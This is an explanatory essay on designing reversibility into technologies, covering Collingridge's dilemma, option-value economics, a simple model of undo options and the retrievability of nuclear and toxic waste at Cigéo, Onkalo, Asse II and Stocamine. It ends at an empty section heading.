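# Reversibility designed into other technologies: retrievable nuclear waste, phased drug approval and adaptive management

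## What it takes for a decision to be undone

Reversibility is the ability to go back on a decision after people have begun to act on it. Several fields that deploy things they cannot fully test beforehand have tried to build it in. Engineers design some nuclear waste repositories so that later generations can take the waste out again, medicines regulators approve certain drugs on condition of later proof, software companies keep the previous version of a program ready to restore, and river managers run dams under plans they expect to revise. French law on radioactive waste, which Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025) quotes, describes reversibility as the capacity of successive generations either to carry on with a repository or to reassess the choices made before them. (Anccli is the national association of the local committees that follow French nuclear sites.)

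A project licensed as reversible can later become too dangerous to undo. In February 1997 the prefect of Haut-Rhin licensed Stocamine, a deep store for toxic industrial waste in Alsace, as "reversible", according to the Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg's *Stocamine* (2023). In June 2025, in a ruling quoted by MDPA (2025), the mining company that runs the site, the same court found that nobody could now remove the waste, in whole or in part, at acceptable risk to workers and the environment. Obel Press' *Stocamine* (2026) reports that the French state is going ahead with permanently sealing in about 42,000 tonnes.

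An undo option is a prepared way to reverse a deployment or a decision. It includes the means of reversing, the evidence that would justify it, and someone with the authority to use it. The trigger is the finding or date that should start the reversal, and the fallback is the state to return to. An undo option lapses when neglect, delay, cost or a change of rules destroys it, whether or not anyone decided to give it up. A waste store with working shafts and hoists still has no undo option if no official has the power to order the waste removed.

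People use "undoing" to mean stopping, returning to the fallback or repairing harm already done, and each can happen without the others. If a factory discharges mercury into a lake, closing the outfall stops the discharge, but the lake returns to its earlier condition only if the mercury washes out or someone dredges the sediment. Even then, people who have already eaten contaminated fish need treatment or compensation to repair the harm.

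Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complained that irreversibility remains poorly defined despite its large role in environmental protection. Any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. The term is more useful when it describes whether stopping, returning or repairing is still possible, which is usually a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that people must work to reverse. An undo option is mainly a way of returning. Stopping is often the first step, and any harm that remains after the return is one of the option's drawbacks.

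### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it does or will do harm and can still change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology easily but know too little about its effects to justify interfering. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

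Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 designers and legislators could have altered it with little difficulty, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the demand for non-renewable fuel. These effects are now easy to see but hard to change. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around an established one, so altering it means altering many of them too.

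Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this, because people who introduce a new technology cannot even list the things that might happen, let alone put odds on them. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage, which they can repair quickly and cheaply.

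Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review Collingridge's analysis of high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. In these cases, long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure made errors slow and expensive to correct. A system of many small units leaves more choices open but gives up economies of scale. Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs when the cost of correction was unknown, because there would be less to write off if they proved mistaken.

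Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility involves trade-offs, and Croy's main objection starts from there. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on air quality, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it or the harm from not monitoring. A developer who wants to follow the most corrigible path therefore can't tell how much corrigibility to build in. The mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial. In an urgent search for a cure, a less flexible approach might be the reasonable one.

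Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This seems to meet only part of the objection. An engineer can often tell from a system's construction how long a change would take, but not how likely or how bad mistakes will be, and that determines whether it is worth designing for faster change. Croy answers that, for most technologies, our knowledge of the effects lies somewhere between complete ignorance and hindsight. A forecaster in 1990 could have predicted the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of the car. Croy therefore asks only that some of the alternatives under development be corrigible, which is less than Collingridge asked for.

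### What flexibility is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied choices between an option that destroys something permanently and one that leaves the decision open. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, meaning one who cares only about average results. Using the average doesn't account for the chance that the planner will know more later, and the planner can use that knowledge only if the forest is still standing.

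The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, works through a small version of the problem. Planners can keep a forest or clear it for farming. They know what the farm will yield. They do not yet know what the forest is worth, but they will find out in the next period. The payoffs over both periods are:

- If the forest proves valuable, keeping it throughout brings 320. Keeping it at first and clearing it later brings 140.
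- If it proves to be worth little, keeping it throughout brings 60, and clearing it later again brings 140.

Someone who waits can take the 320 if the news is good and the 140 if it is bad, so at even odds waiting is worth 230 on average. Committing to keep the forest whatever happens is worth 190. Suppose that clearing it at once would bring 200. A conventional analysis compares only the two commitments and favours clearing, but waiting is worth 30 more than clearing. This difference is the quasi-option value, the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments. Investment theorists use a related measure that goes back to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning adds once one has decided to preserve, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure gives the net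 value of preserving when one expects to learn more.

The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if no information is coming that could settle the question. Waiting can also be irreversible. Governments cannot recover the money they spend on limiting global warming, but the warming that happens while they wait may be permanent too. According to a later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning favours the flexible choice in more situations than economists had generally recognised, but it may not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

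There is little evidence on how large the effect is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. The implied cost of committing now, and so giving up another year of learning, was more than 75% of the average amount respondents would pay. That is a large figure from a small sample, and it measures what people say in a survey, so it probably should not carry much weight.

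The OECD's decision tree for the forest example has no branch for clearing the land and later getting the old forest back, because that is impossible. When a decision can be undone, the tree regains that branch, and someone can act now, collect the early benefits and still use what they learn. But they have to rely on the reversal working, which a planner who waits and keeps the forest does not.

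### Three questions about an undo option

When a deployment goes wrong, an undo option helps only if three things happen in order:

- Someone notices the fault in time (probability *d*).
- Someone then decides to act (probability *a*).
- The undoing then works (probability *f*).

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so *a* is the chance of a decision once someone has noticed the fault in time, and *f* is the chance of success once that decision is made. The chance that a bad outcome ends in a successful return is their product, *q* = *d* × *a* × *f*. These questions, and the formula and numbers below, are this text's own illustration.

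The distinction between knowing and being able to act is an older one. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that controlling risk requires both knowledge and the capability to act, which combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Legal authority and political support mostly affect *a*, and technical competence mostly affects *f*.

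Genus and Stirling's account of Collingridge gives examples of what can lower each of these. In the 1930s a single scientist, Kehoe, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure, dominated research on environmental lead. Anyone who trusted that limit had little reason to look for harm below it, which lowers *d*. Competition lowers *a* because rival firms or states can become so committed to improving one technology that they stop considering others. Entrenchment lowers *f* and makes even a successful return more expensive.

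The value of the undo option is then

*p* × *q* × (*L* − *c*) − *m*

where *p* is the chance of a bad outcome and *L* is the loss it brings. The cost *c* covers the undoing itself and any harm that remains afterwards, so *L* − *c* is what a successful return saves. The upkeep *m* pays for things like monitoring, spare equipment and trained staff, and falls due whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula assumes that one pays *c* only when the undoing succeeds.

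Consider a deployment that earns 10 now. Later it brings another 50 with probability 0.7, or a loss of 200 with probability 0.3. Without an undo option its expected value is 10 + 35 − 60 = −15, so it is better not to deploy. An undo option with *c* = 20 and *m* = 5 changes the result, by an amount that depends on *q*:

| Undo option | *q* | Value of the option | Value of the deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
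| None | – | – | −15 |
| Always works | 1 | +49 | +34 |
| *d* = 0.8, *a* = 0.7, *f* = 0.6 | 0.336 | +13.1 | −1.9 |
| Same, with *f* = 0.7 | 0.392 | +16.2 | +1.2 |
| *d* = 0.8, *a* = 0.7, *f* = 0.6, with *c* = 100 | 0.336 | +5.1 | −9.9 |

In the third row, each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the whole sequence works only about one time in three. An operator who assumes that the undo option always works will expect +34 and go ahead with a deployment worth −1.9. That assumption is harmful here because the operator would have declined the deployment if they had thought it could not be undone.

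With these numbers, the option covers its upkeep once *q* exceeds about 0.09, but the deployment breaks even only at about 0.37. Between those values, an operator who has already deployed should keep paying for the option, and one who has not deployed should not start. Because the three probabilities multiply, the same improvement helps most at the weakest step. Adding 0.1 to *f* raises the deployment's value from −1.9 to +1.2, while adding 0.1 to *d* raises it only to +0.4. The last row of the table illustrates Collingridge's problem. The chance of success is unchanged, but correction has become so expensive that the option saves much less.

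The formula overstates the value of reversibility in two ways. First, it leaves out the cost of failed attempts at undoing, which usually cost something too. If the operator paid the full 20 for every attempt, the deployment in the third row would be worth −3.2. Second, it leaves out false alarms. Undoing a deployment that would have gone well forfeits the 50 and costs another 20. If this happened to one in ten such deployments, the expected cost would be 4.9, about the same as the upkeep.

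Croy's objection still applies to *p* and *L*, which for a new technology may be little better than guesses. But an operator can try several guesses and calculate the *q* each would require. Some components of *q* are easier to estimate than others. Operators can test *f* before they need it, by retrieving a trial load of waste or restoring an old version of a program. They can test *d* only against faults they have thought of. Drills are weak evidence for *a*, because nobody in a drill has to give up revenue or admit a mistake. How organisations have responded to real bad news is a better guide.

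## How nuclear waste repositories are designed so that waste can be taken back out

A deep geological repository is a network of tunnels, usually several hundred metres underground, in which a country intends to leave its most radioactive waste permanently. Its designers want it to be passively safe, meaning that after closure the rock and the engineered barriers contain the radioactivity without guards, pumps or repairs. These barriers also make the waste hard to reach, but several countries require a way to get it back, at least for a time.

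The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011), the result of a four-year project with 15 countries, distinguishes reversibility from retrievability, which people often confuse. Reversibility applies to any decision made during a disposal programme. Retrievability is the narrower ability to recover waste after operators have put it in the repository. A government that moves a planned repository to another site, or leaves a tunnel unsealed for an extra decade, uses reversibility without removing any waste. Retrievability is one technical means of achieving reversibility, and programmes need it only after the first package has gone underground.

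The agency also distinguishes disposal from storage. Material that someone intends to take out again, perhaps to reuse the fuel, belongs in interim storage. In a disposal programme, operators plan for retrieval but hope not to need it.

### Building, filling and closing a repository

The Finnish company Posiva has built a repository called Onkalo about 430 metres down in the bedrock of Olkiluoto island. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* describes its barriers. A plant at the surface seals spent fuel into canisters of iron and copper. Machines will lower each canister into a hole in a tunnel floor and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. Once the holes in a tunnel are full, workers will fill the tunnel with swelling clay and seal it. They will fill other tunnels for decades before closing the shared passages and the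 routes to the surface.

France's planned repository, Cigéo, would lie about 500 metres under the village of Bure, in a layer of clay 150 metres thick. *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026) assesses the project for the French parliament's science and technology office. Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, plans to send waste packages down a sloping tunnel on a funicular. Machines would stack long-lived intermediate-level waste in large galleries and push high-level waste, most of it set in glass, into narrow horizontal tubes more than 100 metres long.

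### The retrievability scale

The Nuclear Energy Agency's retrievability scale, or R-scale, describes six stages in the life of a waste package. At each step towards closure, retrieval becomes harder and more expensive, and safety depends less on people.

| Stage of the package | What retrieval involves | What keeps the waste safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. In storage | Ordinary handling | The package, the building and its staff |
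| 2. In an open disposal cell | Running the emplacement process backwards | The package, with staff, ventilation and maintenance |
| 3. In a sealed cell | Removing the seal and any clay around the package | Barriers around the package, with staff maintaining the tunnels |
| 4. In a sealed zone | Digging out backfilled tunnels, then opening the cells | Mostly passive barriers, while staff run the rest of the site |
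| 5. In a closed repository | Building new access from the surface and new equipment | Passive barriers, perhaps with monitoring and records |
| 6. In the distant future | Mining for waste whose packages may have failed | The rock and whatever barriers remain |

Packages in the same repository can be at different stages. While the site is operating, some may lie behind a sealed tunnel and others may still be arriving by train.

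According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, waste could still be recovered long after its containers have failed, though this would take great resolve, resources and technology. In that sense, waste is retrievable from every repository, even one not designed for retrieval. A requirement to keep waste retrievable therefore needs to specify how much effort is acceptable, and for how long.

Removing a single faulty package during operations is generally part of the normal work, and the basic budget covers it. But the agency treats removing a large part of the waste as a new activity that would need its own licence, and it doesn't expect anyone to fund this until someone decides to do it. The waste would also need somewhere to go. If the country had dismantled its surface stores by then, it would have to build a new one before bringing up the first package.

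### Engineering a package that can come out again

A package can be removed only if it stays intact and a machine can reach and grip it. Amblard and Salmon explain that Cigéo therefore needs standardised packages that still hold their contents after decades underground and repeated handling. Each needs enough free space around it for a gripper. The clay tends to close in on the cells, so the cells must resist its pressure for more than 100 years. Retrieval would be remote-controlled, so the rollers and robots inside the cells must also keep working.

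The outer surfaces of the packages will rust, which will make them harder to pull out. At Bure in March 2026, a parliamentary delegation heard that robots could clean the packages first. The high-level packages would lie end to end in a long tube, so one that jammed near the mouth would block all those behind it. The two parliamentarians want Andra to resolve five safety issues before it starts operating the site, including corrosion of the metal parts of these tubes.

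The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists other measures, including longer-lasting waste forms, backfill that is easier to dig out, and a longer wait before sealing. With each measure, the barriers must still meet their requirements. Easily removed backfill, for example, must still restrict the movement of water. Better containers mostly avoid this conflict because they help both retrieval and containment, though they cost more.

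People need monitoring to know whether retrieval is necessary, and records to know where to dig. Monitoring is easiest while people can still enter the tunnels, which is one reason the public often wants them kept open. In Finland, Posiva must define and preserve the data essential to disposal so that the state can use them after closure.

Removal tests have been encouraging but limited. The agency reported in 2011 that experiments on retrieving containers had succeeded and that several countries were continuing the work. In one of the best-known tests, at Sweden's Äspö underground laboratory, the waste company SKB put a full-size canister with electric heaters into a hole lined with bentonite. It left the canister there for about five years and removed it in 2006 after loosening part of the swollen clay with salt water. This showed that a canister can be freed from clay designed to grip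 it. But the test involved only one canister, which contained no radioactive fuel, and five years is a small fraction of the century that French planners have in mind.

In France, the first demonstration cell for intermediate-level waste is under construction in the Bure laboratory, according to Andra's *Cigéo*. It should give better evidence about the actual design. But no test can yet show how a cell or a package behaves after 100 years in the Bure clay, and removing one package reveals little about emptying a whole section by a deadline. At Onkalo, Posiva plans to place at most 60 canisters a year, and removing all of the roughly 3,300 canisters at that rate would take 55 years.

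### What the law requires

National rules differ in how long retrieval must remain possible and in when that period starts and ends.

| Country | Main provisions | How long retrieval must remain possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | Laws of 2006 and 2016 | At least 100 years; the licence fixes the exact minimum |
| United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules | Retrieval must be able to start at any time up to 50 years after emplacement begins, unless the regulator approves another period |
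| Germany | Site Selection Act of 2017 | Throughout operation; recovery must also remain possible for 500 years after closure |
| Switzerland | Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 and its ordinance | Until closure, without great effort |
| Finland | Government decree of 2008 | No general duty; the decree reportedly dropped a requirement from 1999 |

The American 50-year retrieval period begins when emplacement starts, so waste that arrives in the thirtieth year must stay retrievable for only 20 years unless the regulator extends the period. German law has separate terms for the two parts of its duty. *Rückholbarkeit* is the planned technical ability to remove containers while the repository is operating. *Bergung* is an unplanned recovery after closure, for which the containers would have to remain fit to handle.

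The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that countries requiring retrievability generally asked operators to argue that retrieval was possible, but not to demonstrate it. The Swiss ordinance is stricter and requires the operator to test how to remove backfill and retrieve packages before operations begin. The operator must also build and monitor a pilot repository, a separate area with a small, representative share of the waste. This allows the operator to watch for faults without leaving all the main caverns accessible, provided the waste in the pilot area behaves like the rest.

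France's 2006 law made deep disposal the reference solution for the most dangerous waste and established the principle of reversibility, according to an Assemblée nationale record. The 2016 law set out how to apply that principle. Amblard and Salmon describe four components of reversibility under the law: building in stages, flexible operation, the ability to adapt the facility, and retrievable packages. Andra must review how it is applying them at least every five years, and the whole facility undergoes a safety review every ten years.

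The 2016 law also changed parliament's role. Previously, parliament would have had to pass a law before the government could license Cigéo. Now the government can license it by decree, and parliament votes after a pilot phase, which should begin around 2050. Final closure will need a law as well. Anccli notes that Andra must submit a report at the end of the pilot phase, with the opinion of the national commission that evaluates waste research. This gives parliament more evidence than it would have had at the licensing stage. By then, Andra will also have built the first part of the repository, at an estimated cost of €9.7 billion, and put some waste in it.

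None of the provisions in the table specifies a finding that would oblige anyone to start a retrieval. French law sets dates for reconsidering, which is a weaker trigger. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that programmes agree the criteria for going back before they reach each decision point. Andra has drawn up objectives and success criteria for the pilot phase, and CNDP's *Rapport final concertation continue / Cigéo* (2026), from the national commission for public debate, covers consultations on these objectives and criteria and on reversibility. The success criteria don't settle whether Andra would respond to a failure by removing the waste, redesigning the next cells or continuing to test.

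### The dispute over keeping a repository open

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, programmes that include retrievability give three main reasons for it: humility about the future, some added assurance of safety, and the public's wish to avoid an irreversible commitment. Later generations may find a better treatment for the waste or a use for it. The *Rapport* of the Commission d’enquête sur la sureté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires records that Pierre-Franck Chevet, then head of the French nuclear safety authority, considered reversibility indispensable because a new technology might appear within about a century.

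Public consent also affects safety, because if people reject a permanent repository, the waste stays in surface stores that somebody has to guard and eventually replace. The agency therefore thinks retrievability provisions could keep the project from failing altogether. It adds that the public often cares more about staying involved in the decisions than about waste being easy to remove. If a series of reviews each found no safety reason to take the waste out, people could become more willing to close the repository.

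Opponents of a long open period reply that it prolongs the most dangerous part of a repository's life. The people Amblard and Salmon interviewed generally agreed that Cigéo's main dangers lie in its operating phase, which could last 150 years. About 70,000 packages, some 18% of the inventory, contain waste set in bitumen, which can burn. Air should flow inwards to keep radioactivity in, but fire prevention requires the opposite. Andra expects the fire risk to end once the repository is closed and has run out of oxygen, though the parliamentarians want more research on this. Orano, which stores most of these packages, told them that it has had no fires in those stores in several decades. That is reassuring about the bitumen itself, but firefighters can reach a surface store much more easily than an underground repository.

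Some packages will also give off hydrogen as radiation breaks down the material inside. Andra plans to ventilate the intermediate-level galleries so that the gas cannot build up to an explosive level. Early closure doesn't remove this problem. Experts at IRSN, the former French radiation protection institute, found that Andra had not yet shown it could control the explosion risk while closing those galleries or afterwards.

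Open tunnels also need pumps to keep water out and guards to prevent theft or sabotage. Safety equipment can conflict with security. For example, emergency doors that open automatically help workers escape a fire but may let an intruder in. Keeping the waste retrievable therefore carries a continuing risk of accidents as well as maintenance costs.

Advocates of early closure probably worry most about abandonment. A war or an economic collapse could leave a half-filled repository with no staff, no ventilation and no seals. Andra has agreed to study this risk, including whether it could close the site early as a precaution, deliberately giving up retrievability so that the site isn't abandoned unsealed. Amblard and Salmon recommend that the study also cover how early closure would affect long-term safety.

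The strength of these objections depends on which stage the waste is at. Sealing a full tunnel while leaving the main access routes open moves the waste from stage 2 to stage 3 or 4. This removes much of the fire risk in that tunnel, and workers could still dig the waste out at considerable expense. Keeping a tunnel open is most useful in the early years, when operators are learning the most about how the packages and barriers behave. They learn less from each additional year, while the risk of an accident continues.

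Another objection is that the promise of retrieval helps governments win approval for a burial they intend to be final. Global Chance (2024), a paper from a French group critical of the nuclear industry, recalls that the original condition was that buried waste could be recovered easily. Today's programmes aim for less. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency writes that the aim is to avoid making retrieval unnecessarily difficult, not to make it easy or free of cost. The agency also warns against using retrievability as an excuse to go ahead with an immature programme, and says a repository must qualify as safe without relying on retrievability.

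French politicians disagreed about reversibility when they debated the 2016 law. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who then chaired the parliamentary science office, said it would let future generations stop, continue or change the project for 100 years. The senator Ronan Dantec warned that the definition might prove vague. According to a later Andra brochure, retrieval must offer an advantage, including in safety, over the original decision to dispose of the waste. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the national evaluation commission, similarly said in 2025 that any retrieval has to be justified, since handling packages exposes workers to radiation.

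This is hard to fault as radiation protection, but it places the burden of proof on the generation that wants to change course. Amblard and Salmon acknowledge that some people will find it contrary to the spirit of the law. A parliament in 2100 that simply preferred another method would have to show that the benefits outweighed the doses to workers, and would probably also have to find the money. The critics are therefore right that the choice is narrower than Le Déaut's description suggests, though it is still wider than the choice a closed repository would leave.

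### Where Cigéo stands

Andra applied for a licence to create Cigéo in January 2023. In November 2025 the French regulator, ASNR, found the safety case mature enough for this stage (*Avis n° 2025-AV-016*, 2025). ASNR wants more evidence on fire, explosions, bituminous waste and the performance of the seals, but does not consider these gaps grounds for refusing a licence. It thinks Andra can provide some of this evidence during the pilot phase.

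Amblard, who is on leave from the reactor builder Framatome, and Salmon reached broadly the same view in June 2026. They also quote ASNR's concern that the first legal milestone after the licence is the start of operations around 2050, and its request for intermediate milestones. They propose that, around 2040, parliament's science office examine how reversibility would work in practice. The repository would still contain no radioactive waste then, so parliament could change the design or stop the project without retrieving anything.

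Their report also includes a warning about the regulator's ability to notice faults. Matthias Niemeyer, a German specialist commissioned by the local information committee at Bure, raised 179 questions about Andra's scenarios for the period after closure. Four did not receive a satisfactory answer, though he considered them secondary to the overall safety case. However, the review suggested that the regulator, ASNR, had not developed its own models of how radioactivity would pass through plants and animals. If so, it may be relying partly on the assumptions of Andra, the organisation it is checking.

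The public inquiry ran from May to 16 July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). In August, the inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion with two reservations, on parliamentary oversight and reversibility. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) reports that the commission wants parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reviews of reversibility. Both reservations concern who makes the decisions, so improving the packages or tunnels would not resolve them. The government has not yet decided on the licence.

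If the repository is approved, Andra plans to bring in the first waste around 2050 and the first high-level waste around 2080. The repository would hold about 83,000 cubic metres, of which 73,000 are intermediate-level waste. Amblard and Salmon put the government's estimate of the total cost at €37 billion, up from €25 billion in 2016, while Yaktu gives an official figure of €33.36 billion. An Orano director told the parliamentarians that the increase was only 15% after inflation. They recommend adding a safety margin for construction, operation, monitoring and closure, but do not mention retrieval in that list.

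### Onkalo's licence

Finland is further ahead. On 4 August 2026 STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, published a positive safety assessment of the Onkalo spent-fuel repository. On 22 October the government granted its operator, Posiva, the world's first operating licence for such a repository. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Before disposal can begin, Posiva still has to complete its tests and STUK has to inspect the facility. In August Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, but in October it gave no detailed schedule.

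The licence leaves room to reconsider. Posiva must submit a new safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case within ten years. It applied for a licence running to the end of 2070, but disposal is expected to continue into the 2120s. If the government granted the period requested, Posiva will have to seek at least one extension. STUK expects to learn from the first years of operation and to require changes if necessary.

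Correcting the early canisters and tunnels would cost more than changing later ones, which would be relatively cheap, even though the repository will still be open. If an inspector in 2050 found a fault in canisters from the first years, workers would have to dig through the clay in tunnels they had already sealed. But Posiva's copper canisters are meant to last far longer than any retrieval law requires, so there would be a good chance of finding them intact. Although Finland has no general legal duty to keep waste retrievable, its waste may be easier to recover after a century than waste in a French tube that has begun to rust.

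## Taking waste out of Asse II and Stocamine

Germany and France have each had to decide whether to remove hazardous waste from a salt mine. Asse II, in Lower Saxony, holds radioactive waste that nobody planned to retrieve, but German law now requires its retrieval. Stocamine, in Alsace, holds toxic industrial waste under a licence that guaranteed the waste could be removed, but workers are now sealing it in.

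Planners like salt because it is dry and because it flows slowly into empty space under the weight of the rock above. This movement, called creep, eventually closes a mine around whatever is inside. *Les Mines de potasse d'Alsace (MDPA) et le devenir du site Stocamine* (2024), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, describes how creep damages tunnels in the meantime, making roofs sag, walls move closer together and pillars crack. Miners can cut the tunnels back to size, but if they stop, the waste gets harder to reach every year.

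### Asse II and the duty to retrieve

Between 1967 and 1978, operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste into Asse II. The packages weigh about 89,000 tonnes, of which only 27,000 is waste, according to the German government's reply to questions from members of parliament, *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026). Nobody designed the drums or the chambers for retrieval, whereas Andra is designing those at Cigéo to allow it.

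Brine from the surrounding rock leaks into the southern side of the mine, where mining loosened the salt barrier. It runs down through cracks and backfilled chambers, and staff try to catch it on the 658-metre level before it goes deeper. From August 2022 the main collection point caught less and less, and by October 2024 it was dry. The brine was taking other routes, so staff had to catch it lower down. The total they collected stayed stable, and since March 2026 they have been catching it on the 658-metre level again. But if the leak became too large to control, the mine would flood, and the water could carry radioactive material out.

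Under an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, in force since 2013, the mine must close without delay and the waste should come out first. French law leaves later generations to decide whether to retrieve anything from Cigéo, whereas at Asse that decision is already in the law, which also sets the conditions for abandoning retrieval. Retrieval must stop if it would put the public or the workers at unacceptable risk, for example because radiation doses would exceed the legal limits or miners could no longer control the brine. BGE, the federal disposal company that runs the mine, would make the decision to stop. The nuclear safety regulator would review that decision before it took effect, and the environment ministry would inform parliament.

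BGE has drafted criteria for when an inflow counts as uncontrollable, and in October 2025 the ministry asked an expert commission for an opinion on them. The commission was still working on its opinion in June 2026. Until someone settles the criteria, the rule for abandoning retrieval depends largely on BGE's judgement.

### What has to happen before the first drum comes out

In 2020, BGE published a plan to start retrieval in 2033. In April 2026 it abandoned that date and gave no new one. BGE's *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026) attributes this to outdated time estimates in the 2020 plan, more difficult geology than expected, and delays in buying land that held up exploratory drilling for a new shaft.

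Nearly everything underground has to wait for this shaft, Asse 5. Workers need it, with a working hoist, before they can dig the retrieval mine, a set of new tunnels from which remote-controlled machines would reach the old chambers. The machines themselves have to go down the same shaft. The current target dates are:

| Step | Target date |
| --- | --- |
| Application to retrieve intermediate-level waste from the 511-metre level | Autumn 2027 |
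| Application to retrieve waste from the 725-metre level | Early 2029 |
| Clearing the site for the Asse 5 shaft | Early 2031 |
| Application for the waste treatment plant and interim store | Early 2033 |
| Application for the retrieval mine | Early 2034 |
| Hoist in the Asse 5 shaft ready for operation | 2039 |
| Digging the retrieval mine and installing the equipment | After the hoist is ready |
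| First retrieval | No date |

The members of parliament who questioned the government described this as a delay of at least six years. The delay will probably be much longer, because workers would only be starting to dig the retrieval mine in 2039.

BGE plans to apply for permission to retrieve the intermediate-level waste more than six years before it applies to build the tunnels for the retrieval. It wants to find out as early as possible whether the state of Lower Saxony, which issues the licences, considers the method acceptable in principle.

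BGE must also have the brine under control and its emergency precautions in place, and neither condition depends on the shaft. If the inflow became unmanageable, BGE would flood the mine with a magnesium chloride solution, which should slow and reduce the release of radioactive material. The German government says the supply contract for this solution runs only to 2027, with an option to 2029. BGE therefore intends to buy about 1.2 million cubic metres and keep it in a cavern elsewhere. It expects to pay €173 million for the solution and its transport, and €321 million to rent and run the cavern for 30 years.

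The waste will also need a treatment plant and an interim store on the surface. BGE has bought all the land for the shaft but only about half of what it needs for these two facilities. A landowners' association in Remlingen has not agreed to sell. Inspecting the waste has also been slow. BGE applied in 2018 to explore chamber 8a, which contains 1,301 drums, about 1% of the total, and reported its first camera pictures in December 2025.

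BGE has estimated that preparing for retrieval will cost about €4.7 billion, give or take 30%, including keeping the mine open and the emergency precautions. That is roughly €37,000 a drum before retrieval begins. BGE made this estimate when it still expected to start in 2033. It spent €191 million on Asse in 2025, and six more years at that rate would add over €1.1 billion, though not all of this spending depends on how long the preparations take. The government says nobody can yet estimate the total cost up to closure, because it is still unclear how much work retrieval will take.

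The government still considers retrieval the safest solution and says it knows of no safety reason to abandon it. It bases this view partly on plans that would keep radiation doses within legal limits, including 300 microsieverts a year for the public. These are design targets for equipment still being developed, so they are weaker evidence than a trial would be. The government also reports that the mine's pillars are compressing more and more slowly, which suggests the structure is holding for now.

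### A reversible licence in Alsace

Stocamine opened in 1999, in galleries that miners had cut into salt about 550 metres below the town of Wittelsheim. The prefect's licence of February 1997 ran for 30 years and allowed up to 320,000 tonnes of waste. Local potash mining was coming to an end, and the project's backers promised jobs. In *Rapport d'information sur le site de stockage souterrain de déchets Stocamine*, written for the French National Assembly, Thiébaut, Fuchs and Schellenberger (2018) found that local acceptance had depended heavily on the promise of reversibility, which was supposed to mean that the waste could be removed at any time. Some of those presenting the project called it temporary storage, and many residents understood it that way.

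Article L. 515-7 of the French environmental code covers deep storage of dangerous products other than radioactive waste. It limits licences to a fixed period and requires the products to be removed when the licence expires. Under the same article, however, the prefect can extend a licence indefinitely after at least 25 years of authorised operation, based on an environmental review that sets out the alternatives.

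On 10 September 2002 a fire broke out in block 15 of the store. Investigators traced it to waste that the licence prohibited. The site had working procedures for checking deliveries, but staff did not apply them properly to this batch because the director had intervened. Managers had also ignored employees who had doubts about its contents. The fire and the rescue work poisoned 76 people, and a criminal court convicted the former management in 2008. Stocamine took no more waste after the fire. It had received about 44,000 tonnes, roughly 14% of what the licence allowed.

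In February 2004, parliament added a second route to permanent storage by allowing a prefect to extend a licence indefinitely once a site had received no waste for a year. Stocamine already met that condition, whereas under the 25-year rule alone it could not have qualified before 2022. The state no longer had to choose between removing the waste and waiting two decades, though the change did not oblige anyone to leave the waste underground.

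For ten years the state mostly commissioned studies, and the Cour des comptes criticised this inaction in 2014. In 2011, 10 of the 12 French and foreign experts on a steering committee recommended removing part of the mercury waste and sealing in the rest. Ministers adopted this plan in late 2012, then reopened the consultation in spring 2013. According to the Autorité environnementale (2022), the state's environmental review body, the ecology minister authorised sealing in August 2014, on condition that workers first removed the waste containing most of the mercury.

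### What the partial removal achieved

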